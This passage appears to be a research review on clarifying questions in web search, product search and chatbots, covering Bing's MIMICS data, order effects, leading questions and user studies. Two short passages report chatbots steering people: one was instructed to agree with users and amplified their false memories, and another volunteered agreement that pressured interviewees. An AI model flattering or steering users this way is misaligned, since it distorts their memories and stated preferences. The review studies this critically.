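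Predicting how many clicks a pane will get is much harder than choosing between two panes for the same query. Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2021) tried to do this in *User Engagement Prediction for Clarification in Search*, using the query, the pane and the search results. At best, their models explained about 8% of the variation in engagement across MIMICS-Click, and 11% among panes with at least one click. Most panes in the data have no clicks, so on one common measure of error, their main model did worse than always predicting zero.

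The search results predicted whether people would click the pane better than the pane itself did. A version of the model that received only the query and the titles of the search results explained 8.1% of the variation, compared with 6.3% for one that received the query and the pane. Sekulić and colleagues suggest that the results contain clues to how ambiguous or broad the query is, and so to whether it needs clarification.

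In *Ranking Clarifying Questions Based on Predicted User Engagement*, Lotze, Klut and colleagues (2021) predicted engagement from the text of the query, question and answers, without the search results. Even after they balanced the number of panes at each engagement level, their best model assigned the right level 19.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for always guessing the same level. Adding the predictions to a simple ranking system raised its nDCG from 0.611 to 0.620. The text of a pane seems to contain little information about how many people will click on it.

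### Predicting ratings instead

Rahmani and colleagues tried to predict user satisfaction using MIMICS-Manual and MIMICS-Duo. They measured satisfaction by the quality rating that an annotator or crowdworker gave to a pane. Neither dataset records whether any searcher was satisfied, so their findings describe questions that look good to a careful outsider.

Rahmani and colleagues found that questions had better ratings when they were longer, closer in wording to the query, more positive in tone and more subjective. Ratings were also better for short queries than for long ones, and for panes with at least three candidate answers than for panes with two. On MIMICS, faceted queries did better than ambiguous ones, as in the click data. The gap was smaller on MIMICS-Duo.

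Rahmani and colleagues also concluded that specific questions are better than generic ones. Zamani and colleagues had concluded much the same from clicks, but the two groups use "specific" in nearly opposite senses. Zamani and colleagues class "What would you like to know about ___?" as general, because it suits any query, and "What are you trying to do?" as specific. Rahmani and colleagues recommend the first question because it asks for details about the topic, and criticise the second because it only asks people to rephrase their request.

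Rahmani and colleagues then gave four of these features (length, overlap with the query, tone and subjectivity) to several classifiers. On MIMICS, the features raised the F1 score of one traditional method from 0.61 to 0.93, but a BERT model reached 0.93 without them. On MIMICS-Duo, they raised the scores of three neural models from below 0.4 to between 0.84 and 0.94, while every traditional method given the same features scored below 0.34. Such a large gap between classifiers using the same four features is hard to explain, and MIMICS-Duo has only 22 different questions, so the result needs repeating on other data before anyone relies on it.

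Seven experts also judged 50 examples for Rahmani and colleagues and said what a useful question needs. They put natural wording and relevance to the query near the top, and coverage of the query's different aspects near the bottom. But missing aspects were the main reason Microsoft's annotators had withheld a Good rating. The two groups applied different standards, so it is not surprising that ratings and clicks can also differ.

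### Comparing ratings with clicks

MIMICS-Duo allows a direct comparison of ratings and engagement, because every pane in it has both. Crowdworkers rated each pane from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and separately for features such as coverage and variety. They also compared all the panes for a query side by side. Tavakoli and colleagues first reported no relationship between these ratings and the engagement levels. In a preliminary experiment with the older MIMICS data, they had also trained one ranking system on clicks and another on ratings. The two systems shared only two of their ten most heavily weighted features.

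A later, more detailed analysis, *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification* (Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues, 2023), found closer agreement between ratings and clicks. The pane rated highest for overall quality also got the most clicks 56% of the time, compared with 31% for a pane chosen at random. Among panes that Bing had shown often, the figures were 73% and 43%. Some of the earlier disagreement was therefore probably noise from panes that Bing had rarely shown.

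Quality ratings did not help with the rest of the order. Ordering panes by rating scored 0.724 on nDCG over the top three, compared with 0.706 for a random order, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings correlated only weakly with engagement, at about 0.3.

Even the good result for the top pane is less secure than it looks. On nDCG@1, which also considers only the first pane, the quality rating scored 0.433 and random choice 0.403. Putting the most clicked pane first should earn the maximum score on both measures, so nDCG@1 should be no lower than the 56% success rate. The two calculations may differ in how they treat tied ratings or queries with no clicks on any pane. Tavakoli and colleagues recommend the more favourable measure because a search engine shows only one pane, but the size of the agreement seems to depend heavily on how it is calculated.

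They also tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that is now long out of date. It identified the most clicked pane 66% of the time when given the text of a pane and the human ratings, and 59% of the time without the ratings, about the same as the best single rating. A newer model might do better, and the experiment would be cheap to repeat.

### What a click is evidence of

Tavakoli and colleagues examined two queries where clicks and ratings disagreed. One was "yucca", which can mean a plant or several places in the American West. The most clicked pane offered Yucca Valley, Yucca Mountain and other places. The least clicked pane had a higher quality rating and offered the plant's benefits, nutrition facts, powder and plants for sale. The other query was "why is my printer offline". Users preferred a pane that offered only two brands, HP and Dell, to one that listed four versions of Windows,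 although the crowdworkers rated the brand pane 3 out of 5 and the Windows pane 5.

The search results that the crowdworkers read before rating were all about the plant in one case and all about Windows in the other. People who wanted those topics could use the results, while people who wanted Yucca Mountain or help with an HP printer had to use the pane. Two examples can't prove much, but this account fits the rest of the evidence well. It would explain why engagement is low on ambiguous queries whose main meaning is already at the top of the page, and why result titles help predict clicks on the pane.

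If this is right, a click mostly indicates that the user saw something in the pane that they wanted and hadn't found in the results. That is some evidence that the question was worth showing, but only weak evidence that it helped, because the user clicks before seeing the new results page. Clicks also depend on things that have little to do with what people want, such as an answer's length and its position in the row.

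The absence of a click is even harder to interpret than a click. The user may have found the pane useless, may not have noticed it, or may have had a perfect result just below it. Bing's users can ignore a question and lose only a glance and some screen space. In a chat or a spoken conversation, the same question would delay everyone, including the majority who had no use for it. Engagement rates from Bing are therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant should ask.

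Clicks are more trustworthy for comparing two panes for the same query, as in MIMICS-ClickExplore. Bing showed these panes to different groups of users during the same month, so the search results were much the same for everyone, and a large difference in clicks probably comes from the panes themselves. Every group saw a pane, though, so the data can show which pane people preferred but not whether they would have been better off without one.

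The public data also covers only the American market, and Bing generated each pane from the query alone, without considering the searches just before it. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) lists MIMICS among the standard datasets for this research, but focuses on conversations in which earlier exchanges can make a request unclear. Assistants constantly face this situation, which Bing's panes were not designed to handle.

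## Wrong and steered answers: experiments in product search and at Bing

A clarifying question can only help if the reply accurately reflects what the user wants. Bing's logs don't record what users wanted, so we can't tell from them how often replies are accurate. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, avoided this problem by telling people which product to look for and checking their replies against its description.

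### Finding a product by answering yes or no

Each participant chose a category of Amazon products that they knew well, such as home and kitchen. The system picked a random product from that category and showed its title, description and picture. When the participant was ready, the product disappeared and the questions began. Every question had the form "Is [a term] relevant to the product you are looking for?", and participants could answer yes, no or not sure. After each answer, the system showed pictures of its sixteen best guesses along with the next question. Participants could stop at any time.

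The system estimated how likely each product was to be the target, then asked about the term that came closest to splitting the total probability in half. With perfect splits and correct answers, ten questions would be enough to find one product among 1,024 (2¹⁰). Yes/no questions suit this method. According to *Asking Clarifying Questions Based on Negative Feedback in Conversational Search* (2021), they also take less effort to answer than open questions and make it easier for a system to decide when to show its results.

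A wrong answer, however, makes the target look less likely and promotes products that don't fit. To measure the effect, the researchers compared two conditions. In one, the system ignored participants' answers and used the correct ones from the product description. In the other, it used participants' answers, including the wrong ones.

| | Perfect answers | Users' own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
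| Conversations | 1,025 | 1,833 |
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
| Answers that contradicted the product description | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| "Not sure" answers | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
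| Found the system helpful | 84% | 66% |
| Would use such a system in future | 61% | 40% |

The published study covers only the condition with perfect answers, so it gives an average of 11 questions. The preprint, *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, covers both conditions, and the "11-21" in its abstract refers to the two averages. Individual conversations varied much more, from 2 questions to 48 even with perfect answers.

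Neither average is a good measure of people's patience. Most people in the first condition stopped because they had found the product, so the 11 questions mainly reflect how long the system took to find it. When asked how many questions they would be willing to answer, about half said between 6 and 10. The participants were also paid workers who couldn't retype the query or filter the products, as they could in a real online shop.

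Wrong answers made searches much slower. At about seven seconds per question, the average search took roughly 80 seconds with perfect answers and over two minutes with people's own answers. Far fewer people ended the search by finding the product when they gave their own answers.

The 84% who found the system helpful came from the first condition, where the system silently corrected participants' mistakes. A real shop couldn't do this, because it wouldn't already know what the customer was looking for. The 66% from the second condition is a better guide to how people would react to a working system, and 28% of the participants in that condition said the system was unhelpful. The two conditions had different participants, which may account for some of the gap. Neither group used an ordinary search box for comparison, so the study can't show whether answering questions was better than typing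 a query.

### Why people gave wrong answers

At the rates in the table, an average conversation contained two or three wrong answers. The researchers had already removed people who spent less than three seconds reading about the product and people whose answers looked random.

The wording of the questions probably caused some of the wrong answers. Participants were supposed to answer yes if the term appeared in the product's title and description, and no if it didn't, but the question asked whether the term was "relevant". For example, the description of one product, a set of children's chopsticks, suggested using them to pick up cotton balls. If the system had asked whether "cotton" was relevant, a sensible person might have said no, and that would have counted as a mistake.

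The pattern of errors fits this explanation. People answered a small group of questions wrong almost every time, and Zou and colleagues thought these questions might be ambiguous. Error rates also varied between people and, to a lesser extent, between products. They stayed about the same throughout the conversation, so the fatigue that made people stop doesn't seem to have made them less accurate.

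A system can't easily detect mistakes from how quickly people answer. Correct answers took 6.6 seconds on average, wrong ones 7.1, and "not sure" responses 10.8. It may be better to avoid questions that people often get wrong, even if a correct answer would be very informative. The researchers suggest considering the chance of a wrong answer when choosing a question.

The 17% figure is specific to this task. Real shoppers don't have to remember a description that someone else wrote, so they may make fewer mistakes of this kind. But they often have only a vague idea of what they want, and may answer questions about details they haven't considered.

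The researchers concluded that their field should stop assuming perfectly cooperative users. Six years later, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Oracle Communication* that most benchmarks for AI agents still assumed users accurately said what they wanted. In their own benchmark, simulated users make incomplete or mistaken requests, have limited patience, and sometimes change their goals without fully explaining the change. An agent's question can prompt such a change if it touches on something the user might reconsider. Agents that interacted better with these users performed better, but still did far worse than agents with perfect information.

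Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules that determine when a question changes a simulated user's mind, so their benchmark can't show how often this happens to people. It does raise a problem for any test of steering, because users may welcome a question that changes what they want. A traveller looking for a hotel, for example, may be glad that a question about parking made them decide to hire a car.

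### Moving an answer one place on Bing

People's replies can also depend on how the system presents the choices, without being exactly wrong. Zamani and colleagues tested this with Bing's clarification pane by comparing pairs of panes that had the same query, question and candidate answers and differed only in the order of two neighbouring answers. They found such pairs for 46,573 queries, for a total of 132,981 comparisons.

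For each pair, they checked whether the same answer drew a higher click rate when it was one place further to the left. If position made no difference, this should happen about half the time:

| Answers in the pane | 1st and 2nd swapped | 2nd and 3rd swapped | 3rd and 4th swapped | 4th and 5th swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.3% | | | |
| 3 | 56.2% | 57.9% | | |
| 4 | 47.3% | 57.6% | 55.6% | |
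| 5 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.5% | 49.8% |

The answer on the left had a modest advantage when there were two answers, but position made little difference when there were five, perhaps because people can take in a row of short answers at a glance. These percentages show how often an answer's click rate rose when it moved left, but not by how much, so a very small rise counts the same as a doubling.

In panes with four or five answers, moving an answer from second to first place was slightly more likely to reduce its clicks than to increase them. Zamani and colleagues attribute this to the answers' length, since longer answers take up more space. They trained a simple statistical model to predict click rates after a swap from the click rates before it, the answers' distance from the left and the difference in their length. Length was a strong predictor, especially in panes with few answers, and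 distance from the left mattered more as the number of answers grew.

The researchers interpret this as a longer answer drawing clicks away from its neighbour. But their printed formula for the difference in length, read literally, implies the opposite, so the direction of the effect is less certain than the fact that length matters. The model also helped much more with small panes. With two answers, it removed about 70% of the avoidable error made by a model that assumed no bias, compared with about 4% with five. Length may not account for all of this improvement, because the new model also combined the earlier click rates of both answers.

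This is fairly good evidence that order affects clicks, because the answers stayed the same. The true effect may be larger than the table shows, since random variation in rarely shown panes pulls the percentages towards 50%. Moving an answer from last place to first might also have a larger effect than moving it one place.

This is weak evidence of steering, because we don't know whether anyone clicked an answer they didn't want. Someone interested in both the history of Bellevue and its hotels might start with whichever comes first. Zamani and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and didn't test the wording of the question or what happens when an answer is missing.

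The results may not apply to voice assistants either. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide based partly on Pew's own experiments, explains that people tend to favour the first items in a written list but the last items in a list they hear over the phone. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) warns that the arrangement of spoken options might also reinforce people's existing beliefs, but says researchers have not fully explored this problem.

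Pollsters often deal with order effects by shuffling the answer options for each person. This spreads the bias evenly across the options, so it roughly cancels out in the total. Shuffling is much less useful to an assistant trying to understand one person, because an opposite bias in someone else's answer doesn't correct that person's.

### Questions that presume an answer

The most direct test of leading questions would be to have an AI assistant ask some people a neutral clarifying question and others a leading one, and then to compare their replies with what they wanted. No published search experiment seems to have done this, so most of the relevant evidence comes from surveys and interviews.

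The closest study is a survey experiment with 1,800 Americans, reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2025). A chatbot asked people open questions, for instance about the most important problem facing the country. For a third of the participants, it assigned each answer to a category, told them "I interpreted your answer as generally being about" a certain topic, and asked "Is that correct?" If they said no, it showed them a list of categories.

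Depending on the question, people confirmed between 92% and 96% of the chatbot's interpretations of their answers. Human coders who read a sample of the same answers agreed with 61% to 91% of the interpretations. The two rates were closest on whether someone had a positive or negative view of the economy, at 96% and 91%. On the reasons for that view, people also confirmed 96%, but the coders agreed with only 67%.

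Barari and colleagues see this gap as a sign of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever one is asked. Some of the gap may instead come from coders guessing wrong about what people meant. Saying no also took more work, because it brought up a list of up to 20 topics. Everyone in this group received the same presumptive wording, so the experiment can't show how they would have answered a neutral question.

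The consequences were probably limited, because when people did reject an interpretation, they often picked a closely related category, such as inflation instead of jobs. But asking people to confirm did not affect how they rated the survey, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would be unlikely to notice the problem.

People don't always go along with a wrong guess. Many of the ClariQ workers whose replies Sekulić and colleagues labelled simply said no, but they had been told what to look for. People are probably more likely to go along with a wrong guess when they are unsure what they want, or when the guess is nearly right.

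Pew's guide reports that less educated and less informed people are more likely to agree with a statement, and that the tendency is stronger when an interviewer is present. It recommends offering a choice between alternatives instead, so an assistant could ask "Are you looking for hotels or local history?" rather than "Are you looking for hotels?"

A question can also smuggle in a false assumption. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Some of them then answered 25 yes/no questions about it, five of which were misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The researchers then tested how many of the five false details people remembered as real:

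| How people answered the misleading questions | False memories |
|---|---|
| Not asked | 10.8% |
| Online form | 21.6% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% |
| Chatbot using a language model | 36.4% |

The misleading questions doubled the rate of false memories even when people answered them in an ordinary form. The rate was higher still with the scripted chatbot, but that difference could easily be chance, so there is no clear evidence that a question is more misleading merely because a chatbot asks it. The language model led to significantly more false memories than either, but Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted the false detail about the car, it told them they were right and elaborated on that detail. The extra false memories are therefore better evidence about the effect of flattery than about the effect of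 questions.

Memories of a video also differ from wishes because they can be checked against a recording. The closest test involving preferences is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In one experiment, participants compared short sequences of behaviour, and the researchers changed only the question that asked which they preferred. This shifted people's choices significantly in some settings but not in others, although the goals of the task stayed the same. The wording of a question can evidently change the preference someone reports, but it doesn't do so reliably.

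Language models sometimes steer people's answers without being told to. In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023), a chatbot interviewer began a follow-up question with "I completely agree that AI should not show any bias." The remark was apparently meant to show attention, but anyone who disagreed would then have had to contradict the chatbot.

### Missing options and "other"

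Survey researchers have much better evidence about what happens when an answer isn't on the list. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Some answered in their own words, while others heard five options but could name something else. In the first group, 35% named the economy and 43% gave an answer that wasn't among the five options. In the second group, those figures were 58% and 8%.

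It's unclear which version came closer to the truth. A list can remind people of something important they would have forgotten to mention, which is one of the main benefits of candidate answers. But the list reduced the share of other answers by four-fifths, so it probably did more than remind people.

The wording of an option also affects how many people choose it. In 2002, Pew asked people whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When the second option was "the war on terrorism", only one part of foreign policy, 52% chose it. Similarly, people with the same interests may reply differently to a search engine that offers "Yucca Mountain" than to one that offers "places called Yucca".

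The usual remedy is to add an "Other" option. The AI company Anthropic advises developers who build applications with its Claude models to add an "Other" choice that lets people type their own answer, because the two to four options in Claude's clarifying questions "won't always cover what users want". LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION* describes a similar tool for AI agents, in which multiple-choice questions always come with an "Other" option.

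An "Other" option should be accompanied by a text box. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) tested forms that let people report problems with an AI's answers. Several participants wanted an "Other" option, but evaluators thought that without a text box, it could suggest the company was interested only in predictable responses.

But people don't respond to a list with an "other" option the way they respond to an open question. Pew's voters were free to name an issue that wasn't on the list, and few did. In Barari and colleagues' survey, people chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders thought it fit 10% to 40% of answers. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), which trains a model to write clarifying questions, counts any question with a catch-all option as open-ended. That may be a reasonable way to classify the wording, but it doesn't reflect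 this difference in how people respond.

An escape route therefore helps people who know the list is wrong for them, but not those who settle for the nearest option. People who settle may also miss the mistake later. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people spent less time checking an assistant's response when it had asked them clarifying questions first.

### The cost of asking openly

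An open question avoids suggesting answers, but many people won't answer it. According to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, the share of people who skip an open question on its regular panel ranges from 3% to just over 50%. People skip closed questions less often, since picking from a list is quicker and easier than typing.

Barari and colleagues measured this drawback for a chatbot. A third of their participants received open follow-ups such as "Could you be more specific?" Their answers became more specific and gave more reasons, at least on questions of opinion. But the average interview took six minutes instead of three, and the first follow-up made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out. Those who stayed rated the experience only slightly lower.

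A mixture of the two formats seems sensible. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) suggests listing the possible meanings of a request while letting people reply in their own words, although it notes that nobody has established which format users prefer. For surveys, Barari and colleagues similarly propose a list with a box for other answers, asking for confirmation only when someone uses the box. They also suggest showing the chatbot's interpretation as the default choice in a list. People could then choose a different answer more easily than they can with a yes/no question, but the default would also hint at which answer to pick.

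If an assistant asks several questions, their order also matters. Pew usually puts open questions near the beginning of a survey, because people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to repeat ideas from those questions. An assistant planning a trip would learn more by asking what the traveller hopes to do before offering a choice between beaches and museums.

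## Web-search experiments with good and bad questions

Surveys suggest that people settle for the nearest option when the one they want isn't listed. Two web-search experiments by Jie Zou and colleagues show how this affects the search that follows. In both, the researchers told people what to look for, then showed them clarifying questions that ranged from useful to off-topic.

### The same question with and without the right answer

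Zou's doctoral thesis, *Improving Search and Recommendation by Asking Clarifying Questions* (2021), describes the first experiment in detail. Zou and colleagues published the experiment in 2023 as *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*. The 106 participants were volunteers from two universities, one European and one American. Most were under 25, and 86 worked or studied in science, computing or technology. They chose from five tasks, such as finding the scientific name of Idaho's state flower, and bookmarked the pages they thought were relevant.

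One group had a plain search page. The other saw a copy of Bing's clarification pane above the results, with a question that the system picked at random from those written for the task. Two experts wrote the questions at three levels of quality:

| Quality | Question | Candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | What do you want to know about the Idaho state flag? | Year adopted, pictures, history, designer, colors |
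| Middling | What do you want to know about the Idaho State flower? | Growing seasons, growing conditions, history, color, year adopted |
| High | What do you want to know about the Idaho State flower? | Growing seasons, growing conditions, history, color, scientific name |

The middling and good questions have the same wording and differ in only one answer, the scientific name, which the participant needs.

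People clicked an answer in 11% of the low-quality panes, 17% of the medium-quality ones and 62% of the high-quality ones. The next table compares what happened on the results page after a click with what happened on results pages that had no pane. "Relevant pages" are those that participants bookmarked correctly.

| Average per results page | No question | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
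| Relevant pages found | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 1.17 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Pages bookmarked | 1.56 | 0.41 | 1.06 | 2.22 |
| Seconds on the page | 56 | 37 | 34 | 74 |

People who answered a good question found 60% more relevant pages than people who saw no question, while those who answered an off-topic question found almost none. Both differences are statistically significant.

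The table only weakly supports Zou and colleagues' conclusion that middling questions also do harm; they seem only to have wasted a click. After a middling question, people left the page sooner and bookmarked less, but they found about as many relevant pages as people who saw no question, and the results were about as good.

These figures also describe only people who chose to click. Someone who clicks "scientific name" has recognised what they need, and a careful person might have typed those words anyway. The pages without a question include all queries, even careless ones. So the 60% is the benefit of a good question that someone answers, and the benefit of showing one is probably smaller.

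### The whole search

The results look different over a whole search, which usually took several queries. Zou divided the searches by whether people clicked on any question and whether they saw a good one. The last row of the table divides the average number of relevant pages by the average time:

| | No questions | Clicked, saw a good question | Clicked, saw no good question | Ignored, saw a good question | Ignored, saw no good question |
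|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages found | 2.40 | 3.17 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| Seconds taken | 205 | 245 | 188 | 171 | 136 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.88 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Relevant pages per minute | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.17 |

People who used the pane and saw a good question found the most and were the most satisfied. Their advantage over people who saw no questions was statistically significant on both measures, although the test corrected little for the many comparisons.

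People who clicked only on poor questions found slightly more than people who saw none, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such questions do harm. Zou suggests that a poor question can still contain a useful hint. For example, one participant had forgotten a state's name, and the question reminded them of it.

People who ignored the pane searched fastest but were the least satisfied. Their searches may have been easier, since people used the questions more when they expected a task to be difficult. People who expected the easiest task clicked on 46% of the good questions, compared with 79% for those who expected the hardest.

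Satisfaction also varied with when people clicked a question, averaging 3.62 on their last query, 3.27 on the first and 3.04 in between. Zou interprets this as the effect of a last impression. A simpler explanation is that a question that leads straight to the right page ends the search, so successful questions are more likely to come last.

Some of the results agree with Bing's logs. People clicked less often on ambiguous tasks than on faceted ones, but when they did click, they chose the correct answer more often. People with narrower screens clicked slightly more (28%, compared with 23% on the widest screens), as you'd expect if questions are more useful when there is less room for results.

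People clicked on 36% of panes above the best search results but only 22% of those above the worst, which doesn't fit the explanation that they turn to the pane when the page lacks what they want. Perhaps people who type better queries also pay more attention to the questions. ChatNoir, the academic search engine in the experiment, gives worse results than Bing, so even its best pages may not have given people everything they wanted.

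Inexperienced searchers clicked most often but were least likely to benefit. People who used search engines weekly clicked on 31% of panes, compared with 24% for daily users, but only a third of the weekly users' clicks were on a correct answer, compared with 55% for daily users. Some wrong clicks were unavoidable because the poorer panes offered no correct answer. Still, inexperienced searchers may also need help recognising bad questions.

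### No questions, constant questions or only good ones

The second experiment, with the Bellevue task, tested what happens when a system keeps asking. Zou and colleagues recorded 241 searches by 89 people. Again, two experts wrote the questions. Pilot participants then rated them independently, and the researchers kept only those on which both groups agreed. These are the examples for someone planning a holiday in Bellevue, Washington:

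| Quality | Question | Candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York? | History, facilities, address, homepage, contact info |
| Middling | Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska? | Yes; No, Bellevue in Washington |
| High | Which Bellevue are you interested in? | Bellevue in Nebraska, Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, Bellevue University in Nebraska, Bellevue Theater in Amsterdam, Bellevue in Washington |

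Some participants saw no questions. Others saw a new question each time they typed a query or clicked an answer. In a third condition, the system showed only questions of one quality and hid the rest.

| | No questions | A question at every step | Only low | Only middling | Only high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.33 | 3.17–3.32 | 3.00 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Called the system helpful | 25% | 52–62% | 22% | 50% | 72% |
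| Relevant pages found | 1.86 | 2.19–2.47 | 2.17 | 1.58 | 2.96 |
| Seconds taken | 67 | 102–109 | 69 | 56 | 90 |
| Rate of gain | 0.0277 | 0.0203–0.0229 | 0.0312 | 0.0283 | 0.0331 |

The ranges in the second column are for searches that included at least one low-quality, middling or good question. Many searches included all three kinds and count once for each, so the ranges understate the difference that quality makes.

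People who were constantly asked questions found between a fifth and a third more relevant pages than people who saw no questions, but took over 50% longer. They found between 1.2 and 1.4 relevant pages a minute, compared with 1.7 without questions. They were no more satisfied, although they were at least twice as likely to call the system helpful. When people saw only good questions, the rate rose to 2.0 pages a minute and satisfaction rose to 3.65.

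Zou and colleagues conclude that a system should show good questions and hide the others. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the averages suggest. They don't mark any of the satisfaction differences as statistically significant, and they report no test for the rate of gain. Individual ratings typically varied by about a point, roughly three times the gap between no questions and only good ones. The groups were probably small too, since the percentages of people who called the system helpful are consistent with about 25 searches with only good questions and 23 with only bad ones.

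In the table, people who saw only bad questions had a higher rate of gain than people who saw none, and their rate was nearly as high as that of people who saw only good ones. This is odd, because an off-topic question about a hospital shouldn't help someone plan a holiday faster. Either the rate of gain is unreliable in groups this small, or it depends more on how many questions people see than on how good the questions are.

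The satisfaction scores for good and middling questions were almost identical, perhaps because participants could easily correct the middling question about Bellevue. It guessed Nebraska, which was a poor guess, but one of the answers was "No, Bellevue in Washington", so they could correct it with one click. The middling question about Idaho's state flower offered no way to reach the right answer, which probably explains why people clicked on only 17% of the middling questions in that experiment, compared with 66% in the Bellevue one. In both experiments, having the right answer on the list seems to have mattered more than how well the question was worded.

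Search engines can't rely on experts to write and check every question, so they would need to judge quality automatically. Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this, but they didn't test whether its choices helped real searchers. A strict standard would also leave few questions to show, since Microsoft's annotators rated hardly any of Bing's panes Good.

### When the first question is bad

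Systems will sometimes ask a bad question, and the Bellevue experiment provides some evidence on whether a good one can make up for it. Zou and colleagues grouped searches by the order in which good and bad questions appeared:

| Questions during the search | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Called the system helpful | Relevant pages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 1.86 |
| Bad, later another bad one | 2.97 | 48% | 2.61 |
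| Bad, later a good one | 3.04 | 56% | 2.64 |
| Good, later a bad one | 3.28 | 64% | 2.49 |
| Good, later another good one | 3.33 | 65% | 2.82 |

Searches with two bad questions scored 0.36 points lower on satisfaction than those with two good ones, and asking a good question after a bad one recovered only 0.07 points of that gap. It recovered about half of the gap in perceived helpfulness. People bookmarked about one more page on average, but the number of relevant pages they found barely changed.

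Zou and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression lasts throughout the search. The scores are consistent with this, since people who started with a good question were nearly as satisfied when a bad one followed. But none of the satisfaction differences are marked as significant, and the groups overlap, because a long search could include both orders, bad before good and good before bad, and so count towards both rows.

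The researchers also report that people were five times as likely to click when a better question followed a bad one (61%, compared with 12% when another bad one followed). Most of this difference probably reflects the quality of the second question, since people prefer good questions whatever came before.

Comparing people's responses to questions of the same quality better isolates the effect of order. People spent 31 seconds on the results page and found 0.65 relevant pages when a good question followed another good one, but spent 18 seconds and found 0.32 when it followed a bad one. This supports the idea that a bad question discourages people. But the pattern isn't consistent, because people found even more relevant pages (0.84) when they saw two bad questions in a row.

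In the Idaho experiment, people clicked on 74% of good questions when they had seen no poor ones, compared with 50% after an off-topic question and 47% after a middling one. Some of the drop may be unrelated to quality, because people lost interest in the pane as they went on. They clicked on 40% of the panes shown with their first query, 33% with the second, 21% with the third and 11% with the fourth. A good question that follows a bad one comes later, when people are less likely to click.

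Both experiments therefore support asking the best question first, if only because people are most likely to notice the first one. They provide much less evidence about how many bad questions people will tolerate, which is a preset number in some models of when to ask.

### Predicting whether to show a question

Zou and colleagues used the data from the Bellevue experiment to train TranShow, a model that estimates the probability that a particular question is worth showing. TranShow uses ALBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to process the query, the question, its candidate answers and the titles of the search results. It also takes into account how many queries the person has made and how long their mouse pointer hovered over earlier questions.

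TranShow made the right prediction 75.5% of the time, while always showing the question was right 49.4% of the time and always hiding it 50.6%. The researchers then removed one kind of information at a time:

| Information available to TranShow | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.755 |
| No query count | 0.742 |
| No titles of search results | 0.728 |
| No query | 0.722 |
| No hovering time | 0.517 |
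| No question or answers | 0.497 |

Without the hovering time, TranShow was hardly better than a coin toss. People who had shown an interest in earlier questions were presumably more likely to use the next one. Hovering time may be useful on a computer, but a voice assistant has no mouse pointer to follow, and no system has this information when it asks its first question.

The main weakness is that the training data counts a question as worth showing only if the person clicked on it. Participants clicked on middling questions slightly more often than on good ones, and they clicked on a quarter of the bad ones. A model trained on these clicks won't learn from them to prefer good questions to middling ones. It will also learn to show bad questions that attract clicks, even though it was meant to protect people from bad questions.

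The researchers could have trained the model to predict whether a question would help, because they knew the quality of every question and which relevant pages people found afterwards. That information is better than clicks, but clicks are easy for a working search engine to collect.

The accuracy figure may also be too high. The experiment used only 24 questions, so the same ones probably appeared in both the training and the test data, and TranShow could have learned which were popular. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data. They also didn't test TranShow by letting it decide what people saw, so it isn't known whether its choices would improve anyone's search.

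### Comparisons with something missing

People often ask a search engine to compare things without saying what matters to them. In *A User Study on Clarifying Comparative Questions* (2022), 70% of participants found clarification useful for getting relevant results with such questions. Some questions, such as "Which is better, Bali or Phuket?", named the options but not the basis for comparing them. Others, such as "What is the best antibiotic?", named neither.

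This is a measure of opinion, so it calls for caution. In the Bellevue experiment, far more people called the system helpful when it kept asking questions, but they were no more satisfied. Still, clarification is promising for these requests, because no search engine can know whether someone choosing between Bali and Phuket cares more about beaches or prices.

Comparisons also make it easier to work out what to ask. In *Understanding Comparative Questions and Retrieving Argumentative Answers*, Bondarenko (2023) trained a model to label the parts of a comparison. Its F1 score was 0.93 for identifying the things being compared and 0.80 for identifying the basis for comparing them. If the model finds two universities but no basis for comparison, an assistant could ask what the user wants to study.

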